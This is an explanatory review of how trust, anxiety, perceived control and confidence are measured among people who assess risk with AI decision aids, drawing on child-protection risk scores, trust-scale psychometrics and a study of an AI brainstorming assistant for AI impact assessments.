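# Trust, anxiety and perceived control when people assess risk with AI decision aids

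## What are AI decision aids for risk assessment, and which feelings about them matter?

An AI decision aid for risk assessment is software that gives a person a score, recommendation or suggestion about a possible bad outcome but leaves the final decision to that person. Judges, clinicians, child-protection workers and teams that look for dangers in new AI products use such aids. Researchers study how accurate the aids are. They also study whether the people who use them to judge risks (the assessors) trust the aids, whether the aids make them anxious or confident, and whether they feel in control.

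*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how one Colorado county uses such an aid. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers go through the latest reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. After someone reads the caller's account aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, looks up the aid's score, from 1 to 20, for each child in the household. The screen displays the highest score most prominently. The team then talks until everyone agrees whether to send an investigator. The agency cannot visit every family, so the team sends an investigator in about 30 percent of cases. A wrong decision can leave a child with an abuser or put a family under investigation for nothing.

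The number is a risk score. It reflects how likely the agency is to take the child into foster care within two years, an outcome that the developers chose as a fairly firm sign of serious danger. They fitted a logistic regression to about 500,000 past referrals. This kind of model multiplies each recorded fact about a household (x) by a weight learned from past cases (b), adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

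p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Most of the predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. The developers sorted the predictions into twenty bands, and the chance of removal rises much faster near the top of the scale. It is below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15, and 48 percent at 20.

The model does not use the new allegation. A child with no history can therefore get a low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child from a family with a long file will probably get a high score even if the new report describes nothing the law counts as maltreatment. The workers know what goes into the score, but the tool does not show why a particular child's score is high or low.

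Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a similar tool since 2016, and other places, including Los Angeles County, have followed (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). In Allegheny, the score informs only the decision whether to investigate, and investigators never see it. The county must by law investigate every report of abuse (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), so staff have discretion only over the other reports, which concern a risk of harm.

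### Professional judgement and statistical prediction

Risk assessment means judging how likely a bad outcome is, and often how severe, to decide what to do about it. For a long time professionals did this from experience, a practice usually called *unstructured clinical judgement*. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* describes it as quick, flexible and tailored to the person, but inconsistent between clinicians. The alternative is *actuarial* assessment, which uses fixed rules to turn measured facts into a number, as an insurer does. Nobody needs to explain why those facts are associated with the outcome.

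Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison of the two methods back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and earlier offences, were in each person's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

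When the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the field in 1954, about 20 studies had compared a formula with professionals, and the formula had done at least as well in all of them. In Grove and Meehl's tally of 136 studies, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equally accurate in another 64, and the professionals were more accurate in 8. A clear advantage meant a gap about as large as 60 percent correct versus 50 percent. In most of the studies, the professionals had all the information the formula used and more.

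Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found serious methodological limitations in 89 percent of the studies behind the older systematic reviews that favour structured risk judgements over unstructured ones. Many of those studies used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for professional judgement. A newer meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, included only the 31 studies that compared the two directly, covering 45,673 judgements. The tools still predicted violent offending, and offending of any kind, better than unaided professionals did, so their advantage seems real, at least for crime.

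Some fields use a compromise called *structured professional judgement*. The assessor rates a fixed list of proven risk factors, then personally decides whether the risk is low, moderate or high. According to *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth*, this method predicts violence about as well as a purely actuarial score.

A decision aid like the one in Colorado is a looser compromise. Grove and Meehl criticized professionals who say they "use both" methods, because anyone assessing one person from one set of facts still has to decide how to combine those facts into a prediction. The Colorado team sees the formula's score and an allegation that the formula did not take into account, but no rule fixes how much the score should count, so the assessors' feelings may help to decide its weight. Feelings entered the dispute over these methods early, when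 Meehl's 1954 book, as Grove and Meehl recall, aroused "considerable anxiety" among clinicians.

### Aids that score and aids that suggest

The child-protection tools score a person or a case. Another kind of aid suggests risks that a team may have missed. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes one built for groups that carry out AI impact assessments, in which people list a system's possible benefits and harms and work out how to reduce the harms. The tool sits beside a shared online whiteboard and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. Members of a team assessing a chatbot for companionship and emotional support, for example, write risks on virtual sticky notes. When they ask, the tool gives a hint, proposes a further risk, groups the notes by theme or finds similar real incidents. The risks need to be specific enough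 for a developer to design against, such as a user's dependence on a companion that always agrees, rather than just "mental health".

Scores and suggestions go wrong in different ways. A score estimates one outcome and bears directly on the decision. A suggestion only adds an item to a list that the team is still writing, and an irrelevant item can be deleted with little loss. The more serious failure is a risk missing from both the tool's suggestions and the team's own ideas, and people looking at a full whiteboard may stop searching too soon.

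### Trust, reliance and the other terms

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the field's standard definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A child protection supervisor trusts the tool in this sense if they expect its score to help the team find the child in danger, knowing that a misleading score could leave that child unprotected. Misplaced trust in this setting harms the child and the family much more than the person who trusted the tool.

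Reliance is behaviour, so a team that sends an investigator because a child scored 19 relies on the tool, whatever its members think of it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance if circumstances allow. For example, a worker might learn that high-scoring children often end up in care (a belief), come to see the score as helpful (trust), decide to give it weight (an intention) and then argue for a visit because of it (reliance).

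People who trust an aid may still not use it, because they have no time to consult it or find it more trouble than it is worth. Sometimes they can't use it. In Allegheny, the system sometimes timed out before it produced a score, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), so even screeners who trusted it had no score to rely on. People may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Survey answers about trust therefore can't replace a record of what people did.

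Perceived control is a person's belief that they can influence the aid, the decision or its outcome. For example, a worker who sees a score of 19 on the screen may still believe that a good argument could change the team's decision. Actual control is how much the person's judgement changes the decision. If the team would have decided the same way without the worker's arguments, the worker had no actual control. People can also feel in control of one part of the process but not another. Allegheny's call screeners can report a score that looks wrong but cannot change it, so a screener might reasonably feel in control of a recommendation but not of the score behind it.

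Anxiety is unease about a possible bad outcome. It may be a passing state, as when a worker lies awake over one report that the team closed, or a lasting disposition, as when a colleague worries about every report. Confidence is how sure a person is of a judgement. It is hard to interpret without knowing whose judgement it concerns, because a worker can be certain of their own reading of the caller's account but doubt the tool's score. Willingness to recommend is a survey rating of how readily someone would recommend a system to another person. For example, a supervisor might answer four out of five when asked how readily they would recommend the tool to a neighbouring county.

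### When following an aid is a mistake

Lee and See open with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With decision aids, these opposite mistakes are usually called over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it, or deciding against its recommendation, when it is right.

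| | Assessor follows the aid | Assessor overrides the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Appropriate reliance: the team investigates a high-scoring report and finds a child in danger | Under-reliance: the team drops a high-scoring report and the child comes to harm |
| **Aid is wrong** | Over-reliance: the team drops a low-scoring report although the abuse is real | Appropriate reliance: the team investigates despite a low score and finds the abuse |

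The right overall level of trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell good advice from bad in each case. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a team that knows this follows it every time. The team's trust matches the aid's record, which Lee and See call good *calibration*. The team will decide 90 cases correctly but over-rely on the aid in the other 10. Raees and Papangelis describe such users as merely complying with the system.

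Real risk scores do not fit the table well. A child who scores 20 in Colorado has a 48 percent probability of entering foster care within two years, and neither outcome would prove that score wrong. Before counting cases of over-reliance, a researcher therefore has to decide which scores to treat as recommendations. Allegheny's tool partly settles this by flagging the highest-risk reports for "mandatory" investigation, though supervisors may override the flag. The researcher also has to know the truth about each case, which an agency often cannot learn if nobody visited the home. Laboratory experiments avoid both problems by using tasks with known answers, but those tasks are less like the job.

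Two tendencies can produce these mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when the machine is wrong. For example, a team that sees a score of 3 may start to treat an alarming phone call as a minor one. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, as when a supervisor dismisses a score of 19 but would have heeded the same warning from an experienced colleague.

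A single bad decision is not enough to show automation bias or algorithm aversion. The team may have followed a wrong score because its own evidence pointed the same way, or overridden a correct one because the caller's account was reassuring. To show automation bias, a researcher needs to know what similar people decide without the aid. For algorithm aversion, the researcher also needs to see how people respond to the same advice when it comes from a human.

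### Why the feelings matter

Agencies use feelings to judge whether a tool is acceptable to the staff who must work with it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) reports a study of how the county introduced its tool, carried out by a research firm it hired, Hornby Zeller Associates. The firm surveyed call screeners twice in the first months about their training, the display of the score and its effect on their decisions. One of its recommendations was to increase "user buy-in", which is reasonable because a helpful tool has no benefit if staff ignore it. But more buy-in tends to move cases from the right-hand column of the table to the left in both rows, which reduces under-reliance and, unless staff also get better at spotting bad scores, increases over-reliance.

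Feelings also matter for safety, because human oversight requires a person who can notice an AI system's errors and correct or stop it. Rules that require such oversight are based on the assumption that people can stay critical of an aid while they work with it. In 2019, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out to answer several questions, including whether caseworkers would be afraid to "defy the score". It replied that call-screening supervisors, who make the decision, have full discretion whatever the score. The reply covers their authority but not their fear. Supervisors may be afraid to override a score even though they are allowed to, and even those who feel free to do so may not notice when they should.

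## How are trust, anxiety, control and confidence measured, and how good are the measures?

Researchers can't directly observe whether a supervisor trusts a risk score or is afraid to override it, so they usually ask. They give people a list of statements or questions, called items, to answer on a numbered scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. A good questionnaire is reliable, meaning its scores contain little random error, and valid, meaning they reflect the feeling the researcher wanted to measure. A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid, like bathroom scales that always show five kilos too much.

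### The Jian scale of trust

The most widely used trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system".

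In the original study, trust and distrust had a correlation of about −0.95. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship in which one quantity falls as the other rises, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale. Researchers who agree with them reverse the answers to the negative items, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 answers into one trust score.

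Reverse scoring is easy to get wrong. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of the items to 66 seafarers and nautical students. They say they reversed the positive items so that higher scores would mean more trust, but this would have the opposite effect. Either the description is wrong or higher total scores mean less trust.

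Scharowski and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of scales, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few of the researchers who do this check whether the altered scale still works.

### What Cronbach's alpha can and cannot show

The usual figure for reliability is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, it depends on the number of items (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

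α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, obtained an alpha of 0.94 for the full 12-item Jian scale. Researchers generally call an alpha above 0.8 good. An alpha of 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.57, because 12 × 0.57 / (1 + 11 × 0.57) = 0.94. More items raise alpha because random slips, such as misreading one statement, tend to cancel out in an average.

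Cronbach's alpha cannot show that the items in a scale measure a single thing. A researcher could mix six items about trust in an aid with six about physical fitness, where items on the same subject correlate at 0.8 and items on different subjects do not correlate at all. Of the 66 pairs of items, 30 are on the same subject, so the average correlation is 0.36 and alpha is 0.87. The total score would look reliable, but it would have no sensible meaning.

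Alpha also cannot show that a scale measures what it is meant to measure. A scale labelled "trust" could easily reach 0.94 even if all twelve of its statements were about how much people like the aid. Because alpha is calculated from one sitting, it does not show whether the same person would give similar answers a week later.

### One factor or two?

Researchers use factor analysis to find out whether the 12 Jian items measure one thing. A factor is a hidden quantity that would explain why people who agree with one item tend to agree with certain others. If there were only one factor, more trust would always mean less distrust, whereas with two, a person could score high on both. For example, a clinician might trust an aid with scans of adults and actively distrust it with scans of children.

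In a *confirmatory* factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor. Software then calculates the correlations that this grouping would produce and compares them with the observed ones.

Scharowski and colleagues did this with answers from 1,485 adults in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot gave answers such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, people filled in the Jian scale with "AI" in place of "system". The researchers judged the two arrangements mainly by three measures of fit:

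| Measure of fit | What it captures | Acceptable value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Mismatch, allowing for the model's complexity | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between real and predicted correlations | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | Improvement over a model with unrelated items | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model missed the limits for all three fit indices. The model with separate trust and distrust factors met two but was still well outside the limit for RMSEA, so it describes the answers better, though not fully. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items.

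The correlation between the trust and distrust scores was −0.70, weaker than the −0.95 in the original study. It may be weaker still among people who judge the same system, because half of the answers concerned a good system and half a bad one, and that mix tends to strengthen the correlation. Positive feelings such as enthusiasm also correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

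Both scores differed between working and failing systems. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81, respectively. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep using the scale but report trust and distrust separately.

Combining trust and distrust items into one score can hide differences between users. Someone who has never used an aid might answer 2 to all 12 items, having no reason yet for either trust or distrust. An experienced user who has learned to trust it for some tasks and distrust it for others might answer 6 to all of them. After the distrust items are reversed, their average scores are similar, at 3.7 for the newcomer and 4.3 for the experienced user.

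The two factors might also be an effect of wording, because every distrust item in the scale is negative and every trust item is positive. People who tend to agree with any statement will score higher on both, which pulls the correlation between trust and distrust away from −1 even if the items measure a single attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that theory gives independent reasons to separate trust from distrust. A better test would add negatively worded items about trust, such as "I cannot depend on the system". If these grouped with the other trust items, wording alone would not explain the two factors.

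A later validation did not settle whether the items should be added into a single total. McGrath and colleagues had 270 people read short stories about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a flight-booking app. A two-factor model again fitted the answers fairly well (CFI 0.96, RMSEA 0.09). Yet they kept the single total, partly because they took its high alpha as a sign that all the items measure something similar. That is weak support, since a mixture of trust and fitness items can also have a high alpha. They also suggest that trust and distrust may be parts of one broader attitude, which would be a better reason to use a single total, but they did not test this.

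The choice of score matters little when comparing a good aid with a bad one, because trust and distrust both change. It matters more when an agency wants to know whether its staff are suspicious of a tool or just unfamiliar with it.

Results from other questionnaires are mixed. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports separate trust and distrust factors for medical advice. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, eight different items also formed separate trust and distrust factors among 923 people, although both distrust items were about AI deliberately doing wrong. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) finds four factors, including perceived risk.

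Dividing trust into more factors does not always make a scale more informative. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) separates emotional from reasoned trust, but the two have a correlation of 0.94, so a person's score on one closely predicts their score on the other. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their* (2026) tests another trust scale and chooses a two-factor version over a three-factor one. The number of factors depends a good deal on which items the researchers wrote.

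Trust scales may not all measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* compares the Jian scale with one that Chancey and colleagues adapted to fit Lee and See's theory of trust. The two scales are only weakly related, so a finding about trust on one may not hold on the other.

### Three items, or just one

Twelve items are too many to answer after every case, so McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale to three. One is "I can trust the AI assistant", and the other two cover people's confidence in the assistant and how reliable they find it. People answer from 1 to 7, as before. Alpha was 0.97, which with only three items implies an average correlation between items above 0.9, so the items are nearly redundant.

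The short scale is at least as sensitive as the full one. In one study, people read about a virtual assistant that had recommended either a good or a bad phone plan. On the short scale, average trust was 5.22 for the good assistant and 2.66 for the bad one. On the full scale, it was 5.05 and 3.45. But the short scale has no negative items, so it cannot measure distrust separately, and it has no item about the system's honesty. McGrath and colleagues also chose the items partly because answers to them correlated with people's stated intention to follow the AI. The short scale predicted such intentions in new participants too, but that is partly what its items were chosen to do.

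Many studies use a single item. With one item (k = 1), the formula for alpha reduces to r, the average correlation between items, so an average item from the Jian scale would have a reliability of only about 0.57. A direct question about trust should be more reliable than that, because McGrath and colleagues found that "I can trust" the system was among the items most closely related to the rest.

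Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, compared a single trust rating from 0 to 100 with the Jian scale. Their participants made ten decisions about loans, simulated X-rays or chemical containers, with advice that supposedly came from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague, and then rated their trust in the adviser on the single item. After a reviewer questioned this measure, the researchers repeated part of the X-ray experiment with both the single item and the full scale. The two measures correlated at 0.84. On both, participants trusted the human more than either machine, and their trust in the two machines did not differ significantly.

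This supports using single items to compare groups. But Rieger and colleagues made the comparison only where the advice was always correct, so participants had little reason to actively distrust it. A single item could also miss someone who both trusts and distrusts an aid, and alpha can't be calculated from one answer. A single item is a poor basis for deciding that one assessor trusts an aid more than another assessor does.

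### Anxiety

The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire, has separate parts for anxiety as a passing state and as a lasting tendency. In 1992, Theresa Marteau and Hilary Bekker published a six-item version of the state part. People rate how well statements such as "I feel calm" and "I am worried" describe them at that moment, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". The six-item version had an alpha of 0.82.

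This short form suits an experiment that compares assessors with and without an aid. Without such a comparison, the source of the anxiety is unclear, because none of the items mentions AI. A child-protection worker who has just heard a disturbing report might be tense whether or not they use an aid.

Wang and Wang's AI Anxiety Scale has 21 items, each answered on a seven-point scale. They cover four worries: having to learn about AI, losing jobs to it, its misuse or malfunction, and humanlike machines. A nurse who fears that AI will take nursing jobs could therefore score high and still be calm about following an aid's advice on a patient.

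The 11-item Abbreviated Technology Anxiety Scale is broader still. People rate statements such as "I am not a technology person" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Among the 66 people in the study by Jirak and colleagues, alpha was 0.86 and the typical answer was 2, so most were fairly comfortable with technology. They answered before they saw the study's navigation assistant, so the scale can help test whether anxious people react differently to an aid, but not whether the aid made them anxious. Some items, such as "I am often annoyed when using technology", are not strictly about anxiety.

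None of these scales directly measures the unease that matters most in risk assessment, the fear that a particular decision will turn out badly. Researchers can write their own question about that fear, but it will lack the evidence that supports an established scale. New or borrowed questions can also combine too many feelings. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who studied how people check AI-generated answers, included a question from a standard workload questionnaire: "How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed were you?" Someone who was annoyed but not insecure can't answer that accurately.

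### Control

Researchers often measure perceived control with items they write themselves or adapt from other fields. A typical item is "I could easily override or ignore the AI's suggestions". *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) uses a similar item, "It was easy to reject or adjust the AI's suggestions", and a more general one, "I felt in control of the editing process". Both use a seven-point agreement scale.

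These items measure different things. An assessor may agree that rejecting a suggestion was easy because it took one click, yet feel that overriding is not really an option because of how a manager would probably react. The items also measure only perceived control, so a person can honestly report that overriding would be easy and then follow every suggestion.

Jirak and colleagues use the statement "If my own view differed, I would override the assistant", which measures an intention. It is one of eight items in a questionnaire that also covers whether the assistant was distracting, useful and easy to understand. The questionnaire's alpha was only about 0.6, and a factor analysis found three factors, so a total score would have no clear meaning.

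Perceived control over the process can also differ from perceived control over the result. *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) measures the two separately, in an experiment where people wrote messages with AI suggestions. When the suggestions had a hesitant style, about 61 percent of men reported a lot or a great deal of control over the writing process, and 73 percent reported that much control over the final message. An assessor might feel rushed by an aid but still believe the decision was their own.

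*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) adapts four items from a motivation questionnaire. The researchers reverse-score the item about feeling "strongly influenced by the AI", so more influence counts as less perceived choice. This scoring is debatable, because a doctor who freely decides to follow good advice is influenced by it without losing control.

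### Confidence and willingness to recommend

Some confidence items measure people's confidence in their own judgement, while others measure their confidence in the AI's advice. Irons and colleagues measured the former by asking "How sure are you?" after each decision, with answers from 1 to 5. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants rated the statement "I have confidence in the advice given by the AI" from 1 to 7, as one of six trust items.

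When people rate their confidence in each decision, researchers can check whether they are right more often when they feel surer. If the ratings are percentages, researchers can also check whether people are right as often as they expect to be. Someone who says "80 percent sure" on many cases should be right in about 80 percent of them. A rating of 4 out of 5 does not allow this check, because it does not specify how often the person expects to be right.

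Willingness to recommend is usually measured with one item. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) uses a related measure, willingness to share an AI's answer with a friend, and treats it as a sign of stronger trust. It may be one, but people also share answers because they are surprising or funny. A supervisor might likewise trust a decision aid but not recommend it to another county because that county has different cases or a slower computer system.

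### What an item refers to

An item can refer to the aid, the assessor's own judgement or the thing being assessed. The aid and the thing being assessed are easy to confuse when both are AI systems.

Govers and colleagues tested an AI tool for brainstorming about the risks of new AI products. Before and after each workshop, participants answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Each question began with "If you were responsible for assessing, designing, or developing this AI", where "this AI" meant the product being assessed, such as a companion chatbot, and not the brainstorming tool. The control question was "How much control do you feel you would have?" A high rating means that the person expected to have influence over the product. It does not show whether they felt able to reject the tool's suggestions.

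The same is true of "How anxious or uneasy would you feel?" and of the question about using the product or recommending it to a friend or relative. The recommendation question also combines two things, because people might use a companion chatbot themselves but not recommend it to a lonely relative. The confidence question is about carrying out a risk assessment, so it concerns the person's own ability. The fifth question, about oversight, is how likely the product is to need regular updates and supervision even if its design were perfect, so the answer is an opinion rather than a feeling.

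These ratings therefore need careful interpretation. A team that finds serious dangers in a chatbot has good reason to become more anxious and less willing to recommend it, so a good brainstorming tool could lead to worse ratings.

How closely trust ratings correlate with behavior can depend on what people are asked to rate. Irons and colleagues had 162 people check facts that an AI had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. Participants could consult supporting information, which was either the full article, a few passages from it or an explanation by a language model. Afterwards they answered McGrath's three trust items twice, once about the AI tool and once about the supporting information, with the wording otherwise unchanged. How often people accepted the tool's answers had a correlation of 0.57 with trust in the tool and 0.06 with trust in the supporting information.

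Some adapted items are hard to interpret. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) replaces "the system" in Jian-type items with "the explanation", and people must judge whether "the actions of the explanation" can have negative consequences. An explanation does not act, so it is hard to know what people have in mind when they answer. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), "perceived control" means control over one's personal information. A review that pooled this with control over decisions would mix two unrelated feelings.

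### Why answers from 1 to 5 need their own model

Answers on a scale from 1 to 5 are ordered categories. A 4 on a control question means more control than a 3, but nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Averages treat all the steps as equal. They can also hide disagreement, because a team split evenly between 1s and 5s has the same average as a team in which everyone answers 3. Assuming equal steps is a serious problem for single questions, but a smaller one for a scale that combines 12 items, because its scores can take many values.

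Govers and colleagues therefore analyse their ratings with a *cumulative link model*, which uses only the order of the answers. Its most common form is:

log[P(Y ≤ j) / P(Y > j)] = θ_j − βx

Y is a person's answer on the five-point scale, and j is any point from 1 to 4. The fraction is the odds that the answer is j or lower. The model can be pictured as a continuous feeling of control that four thresholds, θ₁ to θ₄, divide into the five answers. x is 1 for people with the aid and 0 for people without it, and β is how far the aid shifts the feeling. Because of the minus sign, a positive β means that the aid makes high answers more likely.

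Take invented thresholds of −1, 0, 1 and 2.5, and a β of 1. Without the aid, the log odds of answering 3 or lower are 1. The odds are then e¹, or 2.72, and the probability is 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73, which leaves 27 percent who answer 4 or 5. With the aid, the log odds are 1 − 1 = 0 and the probability is 0.5, so 50 percent answer 4 or 5. The same calculation at the other thresholds gives the share of people who choose each answer:

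| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 27% | 23% | 23% | 19% | 8% | 2.6 |
| With the aid | 12% | 15% | 23% | 32% | 18% | 3.3 |

Govers and colleagues similarly convert their results back to the 1-to-5 scale, so the averages they report are estimates from the model.

In this example, the aid multiplies the odds of a higher answer by 2.72 at every threshold. The standard model assumes the effect is constant in this way, but that assumption fails if an aid makes some people feel far more in control and others far less.

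The basic model also treats each person's answer as independent, but people who have spent a workshop together influence one another. Ignoring this can make a result look more certain than it is. Govers and colleagues list adjustments for earlier ratings, AI expertise, education and ethical views, but not for each person's team.

### When feelings and intentions come from one questionnaire

McGrath and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in an AI they had read about, then to rate statements of intention such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". In their last two studies, trust and the other measured factors together explained 76 to 88 percent of the variation in these intentions, and trust was the strongest predictor each time.

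Some of that link may come from the questionnaire. People who tend to agree with statements, or who are in a good mood, give high ratings to both sets of items. People also like to seem consistent, so someone who has just written that they trust an assistant will hesitate to write that they would ignore it. Researchers call this distortion *shared-method bias* or *common-method bias*.

Suppose that trust and intention are unrelated, but a general habit of giving high ratings accounts for 30 percent of the variance in each score. The two scores will then correlate at 0.3. A high alpha doesn't rule this out, because the same habit makes the items within each scale correlate, which raises alpha. McGrath's three-item scale is especially vulnerable because all its items are worded positively, so there are no reverse-worded items to offset a habit of agreeing.

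Irons and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the same three items and people's actual decisions, equivalent to about 32 percent of the variation. This is much less than the share explained in the studies of intentions, as one would expect if shared-method bias plays a part. The difference does not measure that bias, however, because the tasks were different and the figures for intentions include other predictors. Participants also rated their trust after the task, so some may have reported high trust because they had accepted many answers.

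Overlapping items make the problem worse. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) includes "I would recommend using this system to others in similar tasks" in its trust questionnaire. If a researcher used that trust score to predict willingness to recommend, the two would correlate partly because the score already includes willingness to recommend.

Researchers can reduce the bias by asking about feelings and intentions on different days or with different answer formats. Better still, they can record what people decide instead of asking what they intend. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used both subjective and objective measures, so comparing what people report with what they do is already common.

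## How do assessors feel when AI helps them assess the risks of an AI system?

In the most detailed study of this question, teams that used an AI assistant to assess the risks of a companion chatbot ended up less anxious about the chatbot than teams that worked unaided. They were also more willing to use or recommend it, although they had listed more risks. The assistant made no clear difference to how teams felt when they assessed a medical AI system. Govers and colleagues ran the study in Cambridge, Oxford and London in June and July 2025.

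### An assistant that waits to be asked

Govers and colleagues developed the assistant in five workshops with 28 people. In the first two workshops, 12 people brainstormed without AI and then described the help they would have liked. Some wanted an extra team member who would contribute ideas, so the first version of the assistant added a new idea to the team's shared whiteboard every five to seven minutes, whether or not anyone had asked for one.

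The other 16 people tried this version and found its pop-ups "intrusive". One person called the assistant "patronising" because it seemed to imply that the team could not come up with its own ideas. Discussion also stopped while people read the long messages.

The final version responds only when someone asks. Early in a session, it can offer a three-to-five-word hint about a neglected area instead of a finished idea. Its other suggestions are shorter than before, and it shows only the buttons that suit the current stage.

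Govers and colleagues conclude that changing from unprompted to on-demand help "reduced anxiety and increased control", but they report no statistical comparison of the two versions. They compared ratings of anxiety and control between teams that had the final, on-demand version and teams that had no AI. For the first version, they report only comments, mostly about what a tool should do and when. These comments are good evidence that the interruptions annoyed people, but people can find an assistant annoying without being anxious about the chatbot they are assessing. The two versions also differed in the length and kind of their suggestions, so even a comparison of ratings would not isolate the effect of timing.

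### Ten workshops and two systems

Another 54 people took part in the evaluation, in ten teams of four to seven. Six teams assessed the companion chatbot, three with the assistant (15 people) and three without (14 people). The other four assessed an AI system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants, two with the assistant (14 people) and two without (11 people). Participants imagined that they worked for the company developing the system. Govers and colleagues recruited them individually, so these were not established teams.

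The teams used different brainstorming methods. In a Futures Wheel, people write down the consequences of the system becoming common, then the consequences of those, in three widening rings. In Empathy Mapping, they choose someone the system affects and write down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Two of the chatbot teams, one with the assistant and one without, started from a blank canvas instead. All teams then sorted their ideas into benefits and risks and proposed ways to reduce the risks.

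The averages below are for participants' answers after the workshop, on scales from 1 to 5, adjusted for their earlier answers and other differences between participants.

| Question | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Medical, with AI | Medical, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How much control do you feel you would have?" | 2.89 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 2.36 |
| "How anxious or uneasy would you feel?" | 1.77 | 2.47 | 2.71 | 2.81 |
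| How confident "in carrying out a risk impact assessment"? | 3.80 | 3.03 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| How likely to "still require regular updates and oversight"? | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.35 | 2.51 |
| How comfortable "using it for yourself or recommending it"? | 2.74 | 1.97 | 2.58 | 2.63 |

For the chatbot, the study's table marks the differences in control, anxiety, confidence and recommendation as statistically significant, although the discussion mentions only three improved perceptions. None of the differences for the medical system was significant. Even with the assistant, the average answer on recommending the chatbot stayed below the midpoint of the scale, so people had become less uncomfortable with it but were not keen on it.

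The questions about control, anxiety and recommendation concern the system under assessment, so the results do not show how people felt about the assistant. Showing that would take a question like one in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which asks people who report illegal online content with AI help whether they felt they were "just following the AI suggestions rather than making my own decisions". An assisted team could have agreed with that statement and still felt that, as developers, they would have plenty of control over the chatbot.

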